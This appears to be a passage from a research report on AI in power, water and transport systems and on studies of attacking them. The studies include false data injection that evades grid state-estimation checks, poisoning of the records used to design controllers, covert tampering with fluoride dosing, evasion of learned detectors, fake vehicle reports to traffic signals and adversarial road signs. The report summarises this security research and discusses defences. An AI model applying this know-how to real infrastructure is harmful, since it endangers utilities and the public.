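In Google's data centres, AI has moved from advising on cooling to controlling it. From about 2016, a learned model recommended cooling settings to staff. In 2018, Google said that the model now changed the settings itself, within limits that the local control system enforced. The company could allow this partly because data-centre cooling, unlike a city's electricity grid, responds slowly, is well measured and has a single owner.

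AI has even more authority in automated vehicles. Waymo has carried passengers in Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat since 2020 and later expanded to other American cities. Learned models interpret the car's sensor data and help decide when to brake or turn, and passengers have no practical way to review those decisions. Banks also use learned models to refuse suspicious card payments, because a shop can't wait for a person to examine each one. Unlike driving errors, wrongly refused payments are normally easy to reverse.

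Most AI in hospitals gives clinicians information and leaves the decisions to them. The US Food and Drug Administration lists more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices that it has authorised, and most of them help clinicians interpret images. But in 2018 the agency authorised a system that screens for a diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image. Some insulin pumps also adjust the dose automatically using readings from a glucose sensor, although many of them use formulas that engineers wrote instead of learned models.

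Cities have used adaptive traffic signals for more than 40 years. The best-known systems, SCOOT and SCATS, adjust the timing of the lights without anyone's approval, using readings from vehicle detectors. They follow programmed calculations and have not learned their behaviour from data. Google's Green Light project does use AI, but it suggests new timings that a city's engineers can accept or reject.

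There is less evidence of AI use in telecoms and water. Stewart and colleagues report that Southern California Edison, a power company, has given the engineers who run its communications network a chatbot that uses technical manuals and network data to answer questions. This is one company's private network, so it provides little evidence of how public telephone and internet services use AI. CISA names dams and wastewater treatment as places where a control failure could hurt people, but doesn't report how many of them use learned models. The water experiments described earlier used data from research facilities, so they don't show how many working facilities use such models either.

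### When a recommendation is really a decision

Much of this AI only recommends, but that limits its authority only if operators sometimes refuse.

The reasons for buying these tools also make operators less likely to reject their advice. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on AI in grid operation in 2022. The group hoped AI could ease problems including data overload and the growing mental burden on operators. An operator who has too much data to read will also struggle to check the AI's output. Stewart and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on AI can reduce manual checks, so that hidden faults build up until they become critical.

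The share of recommendations that operators accept is one measure of their reliance on a tool, but it can hide whether they catch its errors. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and an operator accepts 990. That 99% acceptance rate could mean that the operator rejected exactly the 10 wrong ones, or that the operator rejected 10 good ones and accepted every wrong one.

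A better measure is how often operators reject wrong recommendations. Employers could test this by inserting recommendations they know are bad into simulator training. The results would probably overstate how well operators would do in a real attack, because an attacker can choose a busy moment and may falsify the readings on the operator's screen as well as those sent to the AI. The bad recommendation would then look reasonable to the operator.

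CISA, Stewart and colleagues, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues all warn about overreliance on AI, but none reports how often real operators accept AI recommendations or how often they accept wrong ones. This is a serious gap because how much authority AI has in control rooms depends heavily on these rates.

The time people have to review a recommendation probably matters as much as their attitude toward it. A planner with seven days to review a change in flight routes can consult colleagues and other sources. GridOptions, which looks 24 hours ahead, often gives operators hours. Someone with 30 seconds to respond to an alarm can do little except trust the screen or ignore it. A recommendation can therefore amount to a decision when there is too little time to check it.

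Operators using GridOptions must compare several plans instead of approving a single one. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this design to reduce both blind trust and blind rejection. But the comparison might not expose false data if the tool calculated all the plans from the same measurements. CISA recommends training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors, or their own senses. An attacker would have to falsify that evidence separately.

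AI systems also tend to gain authority over time. Stewart and colleagues recommend that a utility first run a new AI in "shadow mode", where it makes suggestions that nobody follows, and then let operators approve its suggestions. Once the AI has met a clear standard, such as being right 99% of the time, the utility could let it act alone on specific tasks. These steps are a sensible guard against ordinary mistakes, but a good record on normal data would not reveal whether the AI is vulnerable to data designed to mislead it. Stewart and colleagues also advise testing with deliberately corrupted inputs, which could reveal such a weakness.

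### Why nobody can count the deployments

There is no reliable count of how many power, water or transport systems let AI recommend or make decisions. The closest lists count products instead of the systems that use them. Stewart and colleagues collected commercial products that were on the market in July 2025, and relied on suppliers' websites and trade news for many of their examples. The American list of medical devices covers products authorized for sale, but does not record which hospitals use them.

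Itron, which makes electricity meters, announced in March 2025 that it would add NVIDIA's AI processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. Stewart and colleagues describe the AI functions, which include forecasting local demand and adjusting voltage, only as potential uses, so the 13 million figure is not a count of AI-controlled meters.

Even an operator's own account can be unclear about whether a tool is in use. ERCOT's paper first lists a tool for detecting strange market prices among several that ERCOT has already deployed. A few lines later, it describes the tool as still in development and says ERCOT relies on fixed rules in the meantime.

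Some utilities may not know what AI they have. A utility can build its own model, or it can buy software or devices that contain one. Smaller utilities usually buy, and often lack the bargaining power to make a supplier change the product. According to CISA, the AI built into some devices may need an internet connection to work. Stewart and colleagues write that no widespread regulation covers AI in the electricity sector, so no general rule requires utilities to find out what AI they use.

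CISA has already described much of the information needed. It tells operators to inventory their AI components and everything that relies on them, and to require suppliers by contract to explain where a product contains AI, where the model runs and how to turn it off. But these records stay within the company. Publishing them in full would be unwise, because a list of which plant runs which model on which data would help an attacker tailor false data to a particular plant.

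A regulator could collect the inventories in confidence and publish only totals for each sector. To be useful, the totals would need to distinguish between AI that informs, AI that recommends and AI that acts, and between trials and daily use. For AI that acts, the regulator would need to know whether a command can reach equipment without a person's approval, and whether the model depends on data from outside the company. For AI that recommends, it would need results from tests in which the system gives deliberately wrong advice. The regulator should also record each model's supplier and version, to see how many sites share the same one.

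## Falsified measurements in electricity and water systems

Meters across an electricity grid report voltages and power flows to a control room, but at any moment some readings are late, missing or slightly wrong. Software combines the readings into a best estimate of what the grid is doing, a calculation called state estimation. Operators and automatic tools then act on that estimate.

An attack using falsified measurements works only if they pass the checks that catch faulty meters and then change what a controller does. Researchers have tested both steps in simulations, on recorded data and on laboratory equipment. None of the experiments below took place on a working grid or plant.

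### How false readings pass the grid's error check

Meter readings on a power grid can be checked against one another because power obeys physical laws. For instance, the power flowing into a substation has to equal the power flowing out plus small losses. State estimation software uses these relationships to catch errors. It finds the grid condition that best fits all the readings, then compares each reading with what the meter should have shown in that condition. A large difference suggests a faulty meter, and the software can discard its reading.

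In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009), Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that an attacker can defeat this check by making the false readings agree with one another.

Suppose that the only unknown is a single quantity x, whose true value is 10. Two meters measure x and a third measures 2x, so accurate readings would be 10, 10 and 20. The usual method, least squares, picks the x that makes the sum of the squared differences as small as possible. For readings z₁, z₂ and z₃, that is

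x = (z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃) / 6.

| Readings | Estimate of x | Difference at each meter |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 20 (true) | 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 13, 10, 20 | 10.5 | 2.5, −0.5, −1 |
| 16, 10, 20 | 11 | 5, −1, −2 |
| 11, 11, 22 | 11 | 0, 0, 0 |

An attacker who changes only the first reading, to 13, moves the estimate by half a unit and leaves visible errors. Moving the estimate to 11 this way would require a first reading of 16, which doubles the errors. Changing the three readings to 11, 11 and 22 produces the same false estimate with no errors. The check can't distinguish this attack from a real change in the grid, because the meters would show exactly these values if x really were 11.

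The same holds for a grid of any size. Engineers write the readings as z = Hx + e, where x is the condition of the grid, H is a table of numbers that shows how each reading depends on x, and e is the meters' errors. An attacker who adds Hc to the readings shifts the estimate of x by exactly c and leaves the differences between the readings and the values predicted from the estimate unchanged. In the example, H is (1, 1, 2) and c is 1.

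This attack requires a lot of knowledge and access. The attacker must know H, which changes whenever operators reroute power by opening or closing a switch, and must alter every reading that depends on the quantity they want to falsify. If the operator protected just the third meter in the example, the attacker could no longer make a false set of readings fully consistent. Liu, Ning and Reiter tested their method in simulations with a simplified linear model. Real power flows are not quite linear, so an attacker who relied on that model would leave small inconsistencies in the readings and would have to keep them below ordinary meter noise.

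False data injection is still a threat. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a task force of the engineering association IEEE, puts it first in its list of attacks on modern grids.

State estimation does not use AI, but if a learned controller takes its inputs from the estimate, false values that pass the check also reach the controller. The effect then depends on how the controller responds to wrong but plausible inputs.

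### Early attacks on learned grid controllers

Researchers can study this question partly because of Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions in which teams train AI agents to operate a simulated grid. Every five minutes of simulated time, an agent receives data on the state of the grid and may reroute power or change how much the power stations generate. It earns a reward for keeping the grid running cheaply, and a blackout ends the run.

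In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), Pan, Lee and colleagues attacked agents that had won these competitions. They trained a second AI to choose which power line to disconnect, at most once every 50 steps, or about four hours. It could target only about a sixth of the lines, and the researchers had excluded any whose loss would cause an immediate blackout.

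The attacks cut the performance of the winning agents by more than 90%. One agent normally kept its grid running for an average of 738 steps, about two and a half days, but only 35 under attack. In most runs, a single disconnection was enough to cause a blackout.

This study is often relevant to discussions of false data, but its attacker actually disconnected power lines, and the agents received true readings. Disconnecting lines at random also reduced the agents' performance by more than 70%, so much of the damage came from the agents coping badly with the loss of any line rather than from the attacker's skill.

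The attacks also transferred between agents. An attacker trained against the strongest agent cut the survival of another team's agent from 451 steps to 98. An attacker trained against a weak agent did much less harm to the strongest one, which still lasted 444 steps instead of 790. Pan and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned which lines were critical, not just a quirk of one agent. All these agents ran the same grid, though, so the result is weak evidence about whether false measurements would transfer between controllers, let alone between sites with different equipment.

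Pan and colleagues retrained an agent against the attacker, after which it survived 333 steps under attack, up from 46. The retraining also improved its normal performance, and it completed every run when nobody attacked it.

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021), Chen, Arnold and colleagues falsified the measurements sent to the controller of a simulated power grid. They changed these inputs by no more than 5% and left the grid itself unaltered. The attacker did not know the controller's inner workings or the grid's equations, but could see the controller's inputs and submit test inputs to see how it responded.

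One task was to keep voltages within safe limits. Chen and colleagues compared two learned controllers with a conventional one that calculated its actions from an approximate model of the grid. The scores below are average penalties on a simulated 39-node grid, so lower is better.

| Controller | No attack | Random noise | Matched false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1.41 | 1.55 | 2.44 |
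| Learned, first method | 2.91 | 1.72 | 15.44 |
| Learned, second method | 1.42 | 2.22 | 8.21 |

Random noise did little harm, and one controller even scored better with it. False data of the same size, tailored to the controller, multiplied the penalties of both learned controllers by more than five, while the conventional controller's penalty rose by less than three quarters. The difference between random and tailored data is consistent with the 100-input calculation at the start of the report.

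The comparison supports the idea that learned controllers can be easier to mislead than conventional ones, which the 2017 experiment with forged sensor readings could not show. The evidence is still limited because the simulated grids were small, the results varied widely between runs, and the conventional controller had a model of the grid that the learned ones lacked.

In another test, on a grid of only six nodes, the attacker targeted one power line. False readings led the AI to charge a battery when demand was highest, and the line was overloaded for more than 8 of 24 hours.

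Chen and colleagues also attacked an agent that switched power lines, and its reward fell by more than 75%. But that agent was weak even without an attack, keeping the grid running for only about 18 steps, or 90 minutes.

The paper considers the attacker's access realistic because some information about the grid is public. But an outsider can't normally submit test inputs to a utility's internal controller, so they would first have to break in or build a good copy of it. The paper also suggests that similar attacks could cause a building's energy controller to make a room uncomfortably hot or cold, but it doesn't test this.

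### What happens when an agent's inputs are up to 10% wrong

Leyli-abadi and colleagues noted that the GridOptions control-room tool lacked measures of robustness. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025), from the same European project, AI4REALNET, develops such measures for AI that relieves overloaded power lines. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand inputs designed to cause mistakes but doesn't specify how to test whether they do.

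The researchers ran an existing agent, not GridOptions, on a simulated grid with 14 nodes and averaged the results over 35 runs of up to 28 simulated days each. They changed only the data the agent received. The simulation still ran from the grid's true state, so the false data could harm the grid only by leading the agent to a bad decision.

The false inputs came from three different programs:

- The first imitated ordinary faults. At each step it had a fixed chance, from 20% to 100%, of corrupting one more reading, either by setting it to zero or by multiplying it by a random factor. Each fault lasted half an hour on average.
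- The second, a gradient attack, altered the inputs at every step to make the agent's preferred action look less attractive. It could change each value by no more than 10%.
- The third used reinforcement learning to decide when and how to attack. It could leave the data alone, replace up to three values with zero or a very large number, or shift the inputs by up to 10% to push the agent towards a particular action.

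The 10% limit comes from earlier research, which claimed that state estimation can't detect changes up to that size. The limit applied to the gradient attack and to the small shifts in the learned attack, but not to the random faults or to the values that the learned attack replaced outright.

The agent's total reward and the time before a grid failure stayed above 90% of normal under the gradient attack and under random faults, except at the highest fault rate. Under the learned attack, both fell below 30% of normal.

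Tjhay and colleagues also measured how the agent's decisions changed and how long it took to recover. Each step is five minutes, and the figures for random faults are ranges across the five fault rates.

| Measure | Random faults | Gradient attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed, per 1,000 steps | 6.1 to 33.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 |
| Similarity of new action to original (1 = identical) | 0.004 to 0.005 | 0.240 | 0.025 |
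| Declines in reward, per 1,000 steps | 0.64 to 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Length of a decline in reward, in steps | 431 to 480 | 476 | 424 |
| Recovery of reward, in steps | 393 to 527 | 467 | 518 |
| Gap between normal and actual reward, per 1,000 steps | 47 to 146 | 10 | 109 |
| Time for the grid to drift from its normal course, in steps | 190 to 257 | 261 | 169 |
| Time for the grid to return towards it, in steps | 288 to 339 | 452 | 1,057 |

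The learned attack changed about one decision in 19, yet the grid failed in less than a third of the usual time. Timing probably explains much of this, since a wrong action matters most when a line is already close to its limit. The gradient attack was active at every step but changed only about one decision in 600, often to a fairly similar action.

That result is mildly reassuring about small, carefully matched falsifications. Making the agent's top-ranked action look worse doesn't change its choice unless another action then ranks higher, and shifts of 10% were rarely enough to do that. Chen and colleagues did far more damage with shifts of 5%, but on different tasks and against different controllers, so one learned controller's robustness doesn't show that others share it.

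The learned attack is harder to interpret because it combined small shifts with crude replacements, and the paper doesn't separate their effects. A reading that suddenly drops to zero might fool the agent, but an operator or the error check might catch it. The paper describes no such check between the false data and the agent. The study therefore shows that a well-timed attack on the inputs can bring down this simulated grid, but not that changes too small to detect can do it.

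The recovery times also call for some caution. Tjhay and colleagues write that declines and recoveries lasted longer under the gradient attack than under random faults, but their reward averages don't fully support this, because some of the random faults led to longer declines and recoveries. After the learned attack, the grid took 1,057 steps, or more than three and a half days, to return towards its normal course. However, recovery can be measured only while the grid is still running, and many of those runs ended early.

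Recovery time can vary widely in individual runs. After one large disturbance from the learned attack, the agent returned the grid to its normal course in about 20 steps, or less than two hours. Recovering from a smaller disturbance soon afterwards took about 200 steps.

The gradient attack would require an attacker to intercept the agent's inputs and submit many test inputs. The learned attack would also require a realistic simulation in which to practise against the same agent. This kind of AI is meant to be used with a human operator who can reject its recommendations, but in the study's simulation the agent's actions took effect directly. The results therefore most closely reflect what would happen in a control room whose staff accept everything the AI suggests.

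Tjhay and colleagues leave open what scores would make such a system safe enough to certify.

### Poisoning the records used to design a controller

The attacks described so far work while a controller is running. With data poisoning, an attacker can do the work beforehand and then leave.

Engineers traditionally build a mathematical model of the equipment, then calculate a controller that keeps the model stable. Some newer methods skip the model. Engineers vary the inputs to the equipment, record how it responds, and calculate the controller directly from the recording. This saves work but removes a stage at which someone might notice that the data make no sense.

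In April 2026, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues proved in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* that an attacker can alter the recording so that any controller of a common type that looks stable to the engineers will make the real equipment unstable. The attacker doesn't need a model of the equipment or knowledge of how the engineers calculate the controller.

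A case with one variable shows why. Suppose a machine's distance from its target is multiplied by a fixed number at every time step. The machine settles down if that number is between −1 and 1, and the error grows if it is greater than 1. If the false recording makes the number look 2 lower than it is, engineers who choose a controller that appears to give 0.5 will actually get 2.5. An error of 1 then becomes 2.5 at the next step and 6.25 at the one after.

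The engineers' exact choice of controller makes no difference, because a shift of 2 turns every apparent number between −1 and 1 into a real one between 1 and 3, which makes the machine unstable. A shift of 1.5 would put the real number between 0.5 and 2.5, so the engineers might happen to choose a controller that works. Digge and colleagues proved that 2 is also the smallest shift of this kind that guarantees instability when there are many variables.

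The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The equipment behaves linearly, so that doubling a disturbance doubles the response.
- Sensors measure every variable that describes its condition.
- The engineers' experiment varies the inputs enough to reveal how the equipment behaves.
- The attacker can read the whole recording and replace the measured conditions in it.

Real plants often violate the first two. The last describes someone who has broken into a company's data store, which fits CISA's warning about gathering sensor data in one place.

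Digge and colleagues tested the attack in a simulation of a chemical reactor with four variables. The design software accepted the false data and reported that the controller was stable, but the simulated reactor went out of control. The attack also worked when they added moderate measurement noise.

The attack's main weakness is that the false values grow rapidly, so the false recording soon looks very different from the true one. An engineer who knows the reactor's normal range would have a good chance of noticing, and so would anyone who kept a separate copy of the data. Digge and colleagues consider the attack hard to detect because the altered values still form a mathematically consistent history, which may be true for software that checks only consistency. They suggest that an attacker who knew more about the expected controller might manage with smaller changes, but they leave this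 for future research.

The controller in this study is a set of fixed multipliers calculated from data, which is much simpler than a neural network. The proof therefore does not cover most of what people usually call AI, but it shows that poisoning can be dangerous even when the learning method is simple and well understood.

### Hiding a change in drinking water

An attacker who changes a physical process usually also has to hide the result, or the next true reading will show the change. Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants*, using the example of fluoride, which many waterworks add to drinking water in small, controlled doses.

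In this scenario, an attacker on the network between the controller and the equipment changes the controller's commands so that the fluoride level moves away from its target. The attacker also predicts the effect of this change and subtracts it from the measurements sent back to the controller. If the prediction is perfect, the measurements that reach the controller look normal.

A prediction is never perfect, and the mistake shows up in the readings. Its size is

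visible error = error in the attacker's model × hidden change.

If an attacker raises the fluoride level by 20% and their model of the plant is 5% wrong, the falsified readings drift by 1% of the normal level. That drift may be too small to detect at a plant with noisy sensors, but it might be detectable where readings are normally very steady. An attacker can also make the change slowly to keep the deviation small at any one moment.

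Mattos and colleagues tested two ways to detect the attack. CUSUM, a common method, adds up small deviations and raises an alarm when the total is suspiciously large. PASAD learns the normal pattern of a sensor's readings over time and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. They ran 10,201 simulations, covering changes in the fluoride level of up to 100% in either direction and errors of up to 10% in the attacker's model. Further simulations varied the amount of noise.

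Both methods missed some attacks, mainly small changes made by attackers with accurate models. CUSUM detected some small errors that PASAD missed, but it was less consistent and had to be retuned whenever the noise level changed. In an example where both detected the attack, PASAD did so sooner and by a much wider margin.

The simulations probably favoured the defenders. Mattos and colleagues set the alarm thresholds just above the highest values that occurred without an attack, which produced no false alarms in a simulated plant where little changed apart from the attacks. Conditions in a real plant also change with the seasons, repairs and ageing equipment, so its staff might have to raise the thresholds and would then miss more attacks.

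The equations came from data that an earlier study had collected at a working treatment plant in Malaysia, but nobody attacked that plant or a test installation. The controller was conventional, with no learned model. False readings would also hide the true fluoride level from a learned controller that relied on the same measurements.

Besides falsifying a sensor, this attacker must read and alter traffic in both directions and already know how the plant responds to changes in dose. Anyone with that much control over commands can do damage without deceiving a model, which supports the view that ordinary intrusion is the bigger danger. The false readings give the attacker more time by delaying staff from noticing that something is wrong.

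Mattos and colleagues collected 30 publicly known attacks on water and wastewater facilities over 11 years and found that none had contaminated the water supply. They attribute this largely to operators who noticed abnormal activity and switched to manual control. A successful covert attack would hide that activity, so operators would not know to intervene unless they had another source of information, such as laboratory samples.

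The 30 cases contain little evidence that attackers study a plant's behaviour as carefully as this method requires. Mattos and colleagues think this is more likely because investigators fail to detect such preparation than because it is rare, but their evidence is indirect. For example, some intruders stayed inside a network for a long time before doing anything visible.

### Deceiving a learned detector on laboratory equipment

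Some operators use learned models to look for signs of attack, and attackers may try to deceive these models too. Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Baiting AI*. They built a small system that mixes liquids in a tank, using real industrial hardware, and trained an AI to disrupt the mixing without being noticed, which was meant to gradually wear out the equipment and spoil the product.

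They measured success by the fall in recall, the share of attacks that a detector catches. The AI faced five types of neural network.

| What the attacker knew about the detector | Fall in recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing about its design or the data it used | About 17% to 28% |
| Some details | About 29% to 69% |
| Everything, including the features it relied on | Up to almost 100% |

The attacker's knowledge of the target made a large difference, as it did in the water-plant data of Nishad and colleagues. An attacker without inside knowledge made the detectors clearly worse but far from useless, while one with full knowledge left at least one of them detecting almost nothing. Keeping a detector's details secret therefore gives an operator some protection, although an intruder who has spent months on the network may learn them.

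This is stronger evidence than a simulation because real signals travelled between real devices, but it concerns a slightly different danger. The attack worked mainly by disturbing the timing of signals and did not depend on false readings. It deceived an AI detector, while a conventional program controlled the tank. The attacker also needed access to the part of the network that connects the controller to the equipment.

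Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to work best on processes such as blending, dosing and filtering, where small delays are hard to notice. Fast-moving machinery and safety systems would be harder targets, because even a delay of a few milliseconds can stand out. The study left out detectors that check whether a plant's readings are consistent with its physics.

### Why attacks on images often fail on a plant

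Falsified readings from a plant have to match the relations among its sensors, as in the tests on water data described earlier. This constraint is largely absent in photographs, where an attacker can alter each pixel separately because pixels can take almost any combination of values.

Nishad and colleagues explain that some plants check readings against these relations, separately from any learned model. An attack method borrowed from image recognition may fool the model and still fail, because the altered readings describe something that couldn't happen.

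On recorded data from loans, computer networks, medicine and industrial plants, the researchers' own method, which respects the relations, beat the strongest earlier method by 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points. The wide range suggests that how much an attacker gains by designing an attack around these relations depends heavily on the system. The method also ran at least 45 times as fast as the quickest alternative, so computing time is unlikely to limit an attacker who has the full access these tests assumed.

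In the three-meter example, the relations rule out readings of 13, 10 and 20, and almost every other combination an attacker might try at random, but not 11, 11 and 22, which a grid in a different condition would produce. An attacker who knows the relations can therefore still send false readings that are consistent with each other, but only if they match a condition that could really occur.

The need to keep false data believable limits what an attacker can make a controller do. False data showing a plausible rise in demand may lead the controller to start another pump, but probably not to take an action that makes sense only in an impossible situation. Whether believable false data is enough to cause harm depends on the plant.

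Many inputs that a learned controller may use, such as weather forecasts, electricity prices and demand predictions, cannot be checked against other measurements using physical laws. An operator can compare them with other sources or past values, but a false figure within the normal range may go undetected.

An extra sensor can help reveal falsified physical measurements if the attacker can't reach it. In the example, a fourth meter on a separate link would still show x as 10 while the other readings put it at 11. The operator would know from the mismatch that something was wrong, though not immediately which value was right.

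## False signals to vehicles, traffic lights and navigation

Cars, ships and aircraft depend on information that outsiders can imitate or block. Road signs are unguarded, some experimental traffic lights take radio messages from passing cars, and a transmitter on a truck can jam the satellite signals that navigation receivers need. At a waterworks, by contrast, an attacker usually has to break in before falsifying a reading, because the waterworks owns its sensors and most of the links between them.

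An attacker can therefore reach the inputs much more easily than those of a closed plant. The false input must still change a decision, and that decision must still cause harm. Most research on transport does not test both steps.

### One car sending false messages to a junction

Connected vehicles regularly broadcast their position and speed by radio. The US Department of Transportation sponsored a system called I-SIG that uses these messages to time traffic lights. In tests at junctions in Arizona and California, it cut total delay by 26.6%.

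In 2018, Chen, Yin and colleagues studied how much congestion a single car could cause by sending false data to the I-SIG traffic signal system (*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*). They assumed that the system checked the digital signature on every message. A signature shows which device sent a message, but not whether the car's reported location is true.

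The team filmed an hour of afternoon traffic at a real junction, counted the vehicles by hand and recreated the junction in a simulator. The attack's effect depended on how many vehicles had radios and how many stages ahead the software planned. Each stage covers one group of lights. The table shows the increase in total delay.

| Vehicles with radios | Planning two stages ahead | Planning five stages ahead |
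|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

The default plan covered two stages because roadside computers of the time were too slow for longer plans. With such a short plan, the last vehicle due to arrive had far too much influence on the lights. In separate tests on single moments of traffic, false data raised delay by up to 68.1%. That would make delay 23.4% higher than if the junction had never had I-SIG (0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.234).

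Planning five stages ahead almost solved the problem when every vehicle had a radio. When some did not, the software had to estimate where those vehicles were, and one false message could add a long, nonexistent queue to its estimate. Real queues of left-turning cars then grew until they blocked the lanes beside them. On one blocked approach, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute.

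Chen and colleagues called the period when only some vehicles have radios the most urgent problem. The US government was then proposing to require radios in new cars, and estimated that it would take 25 to 30 years for 95% of vehicles to have them.

I-SIG calculates its plans with a programmed method rather than a learned controller, so the study is evidence about false messages in general. Shen, Wan and colleagues, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, later explored a defence that compares the messages with roadside sensor readings and regular traffic patterns. An attacker would then have to falsify the sensor readings too.

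### Overstating a queue to a learned controller

The newest work, *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026), uses a simulation of a real junction in Cologne to test a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Every ten seconds, the controller receives the length of the queue in each of eight lanes and how long the first car in each queue has waited. It then picks one of eight combinations of green lights, none of which lets conflicting streams of traffic go at once.

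Without an attack, vehicles waited 5.3 seconds on average, compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed timetable. The attacker could see only one of the junction's four approaches, and could only add imaginary vehicles to the reports from that approach's two lanes.

| How the attacker chose the number of false vehicles | Average wait, up to 10 per lane | Average wait, up to 20 per lane |
|---|---|---|
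| At random | 9.8 seconds | 16.2 seconds |
| With a home-made imitation of the controller | 15.4 seconds | 27.2 seconds |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 seconds | 28.4 seconds |

Tailoring the data to the controller barely helped the attacker. In a separate comparison, an attacker who knew the controller's inner workings raised the average wait to 17.0 seconds, while one who had only an imitation of the controller raised it to 16.4 seconds.

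In the earlier example with 100 inputs, knowing the weights mattered because the attacker had to choose whether to raise or lower each input. Here the attacker can reach only two inputs and can only raise them, so there is little to work out. An attack on this controller would therefore not require precisely matched inputs. Some researchers are reassured that real attackers don't calculate such inputs, but that reassurance doesn't apply here.

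The attack also shifted delay onto other road users. With up to ten false vehicles per lane, the average wait fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on the attacker's approach and rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the other three. A driver might launch such an attack just to get through the junction faster.

Saleh and colleagues' main figures come from an unusually vulnerable controller. When they attacked five other controllers that they had trained separately, the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. They don't claim that one car could pose as 20, so an attacker might need several false identities, or control of the device that reports for the whole approach.

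Even under the worst attack in the table, waits were shorter than with the fixed timetable. The paper, which the researchers have submitted for publication, covers one junction. It does not test any defences, but it suggests a simple one, rejecting any reported queue that grows faster than real traffic could.

Neither team made the lights turn green for crossing streams of traffic at the same time, so the direct harm in both studies is delay. That delay could still be fatal if an ambulance is in the queue. False radio messages would not affect adaptive signals such as SCOOT, which rely on their own vehicle detectors.

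### How a false sign could reach the brakes

In an automated car, an error at the camera has to survive several steps before the car does anything dangerous:

1. The camera photographs the scene, and software prepares the image.
2. Learned models find the sign in the image and classify it.
3. The car combines the result with earlier images and, in many designs, with other sensors and a map.
4. A planner chooses an action, such as stopping, slowing down or changing lanes.
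5. Control software turns that action into braking and steering.

*Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a simulator study, notes that stickers or projected light can cause a car's software to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. If nothing corrects the mistake, the car may drive into the junction without stopping. Either a map that records the stop sign or a clear view of crossing traffic could correct it.

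Lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, can also pass errors to the planner. A false reflection can look like an obstacle, and the planner may brake or steer in response. Choi and colleagues cite earlier attacks that misled lidar and cameras even in systems that combine several sensors.

Recent physical tests focus on the second step, and the most realistic of them used production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested the sign-recognition systems of two leading brands. Researchers drove each car past a manipulated sign ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the sign either straight ahead or off to the side. In 97% of the runs, the car's screen showed the intended false sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning of children crossing.

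That is a high success rate against equipment people own, but the test checked only what the cars displayed on screen. A false limit of 5 km/h might slow a car whose cruise control obeys signs, or it might only confuse the driver. One of the cars could not recognise stop signs, so the test focused on speed limits. Rain or darkness could also change the result.

Other tests used recognition models outside a car. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes an attack that places patterns along the edges of signs. The researchers printed the altered signs and photographed them from various distances and angles. The attack succeeded close to 80% of the time when they had full knowledge of the model, and it still worked to some extent on models they did not know. But they printed the signs on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs.

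*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes attacks that use light people can't see but many cameras can. Its scenarios include making a model classify a speed limit sign as the highest limit in the model's set, or a stop sign as a speed limit. The target models classified about 99% of ordinary signs correctly. Because the light is invisible to people, a road inspector might see nothing wrong with a sign under attack.

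### Why fooling the camera may not be enough

A car whose camera has been fooled by a false obstacle may drive round it instead of stopping, as in the toy example from Choi and colleagues described earlier. Their model car has six states: stopped, accelerating, keeping its lane, slowing down, passing and parking. An attacker who wants the car to stop may have to move it through other states first, and the easiest first change to cause may not lead to a stop.

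Suppose an attacker can use false data to make a car slow down 90% of the time, but can then bring it to a halt in only 20% of those cases. This route works in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of attempts. False data that makes the car start parking might work only half the time, but if the attacker can then stop the car in 80% of those cases, this route works in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of attempts. Both figures ignore the chance that the car stops for unrelated reasons. A test of the camera alone would wrongly rank the first route higher, because it would measure only the first step of each attack.

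The attacker might have to make several lanes look blocked at once if the planner tends to pass obstacles. This takes more false data, and all of it has to be consistent. The planner's tendencies therefore affect how much work the attacker must do, and Choi and colleagues ask whether designers could rearrange the states to make a car harder to manipulate.

A failed attack can still be dangerous, because the car may change lanes to avoid a false obstacle, perhaps in heavy traffic. The model leaves out attacks that cause an action neither the attacker nor the designers intended. It also assumes the attacker knows all the car's states and the chance of success in each one. The paper, a work in progress from November 2026, presents a method but no field test, so it cannot show how often an attack on a real car would succeed.

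### Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

A navigation receiver normally needs signals from four satellites to calculate its position. The signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and are very weak when they arrive. Jamming drowns them out so that the receiver loses its position, while spoofing replaces them with false ones so that it reports the wrong position (UK Hydrographic Office, 2025).

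Only spoofing supplies the kind of false data that matters for AI, but many public records count it together with jamming as interference. Armed forces cause much of this interference while trying to stop drones and missiles, and it also affects civilian ships and aircraft that happen to be within range.

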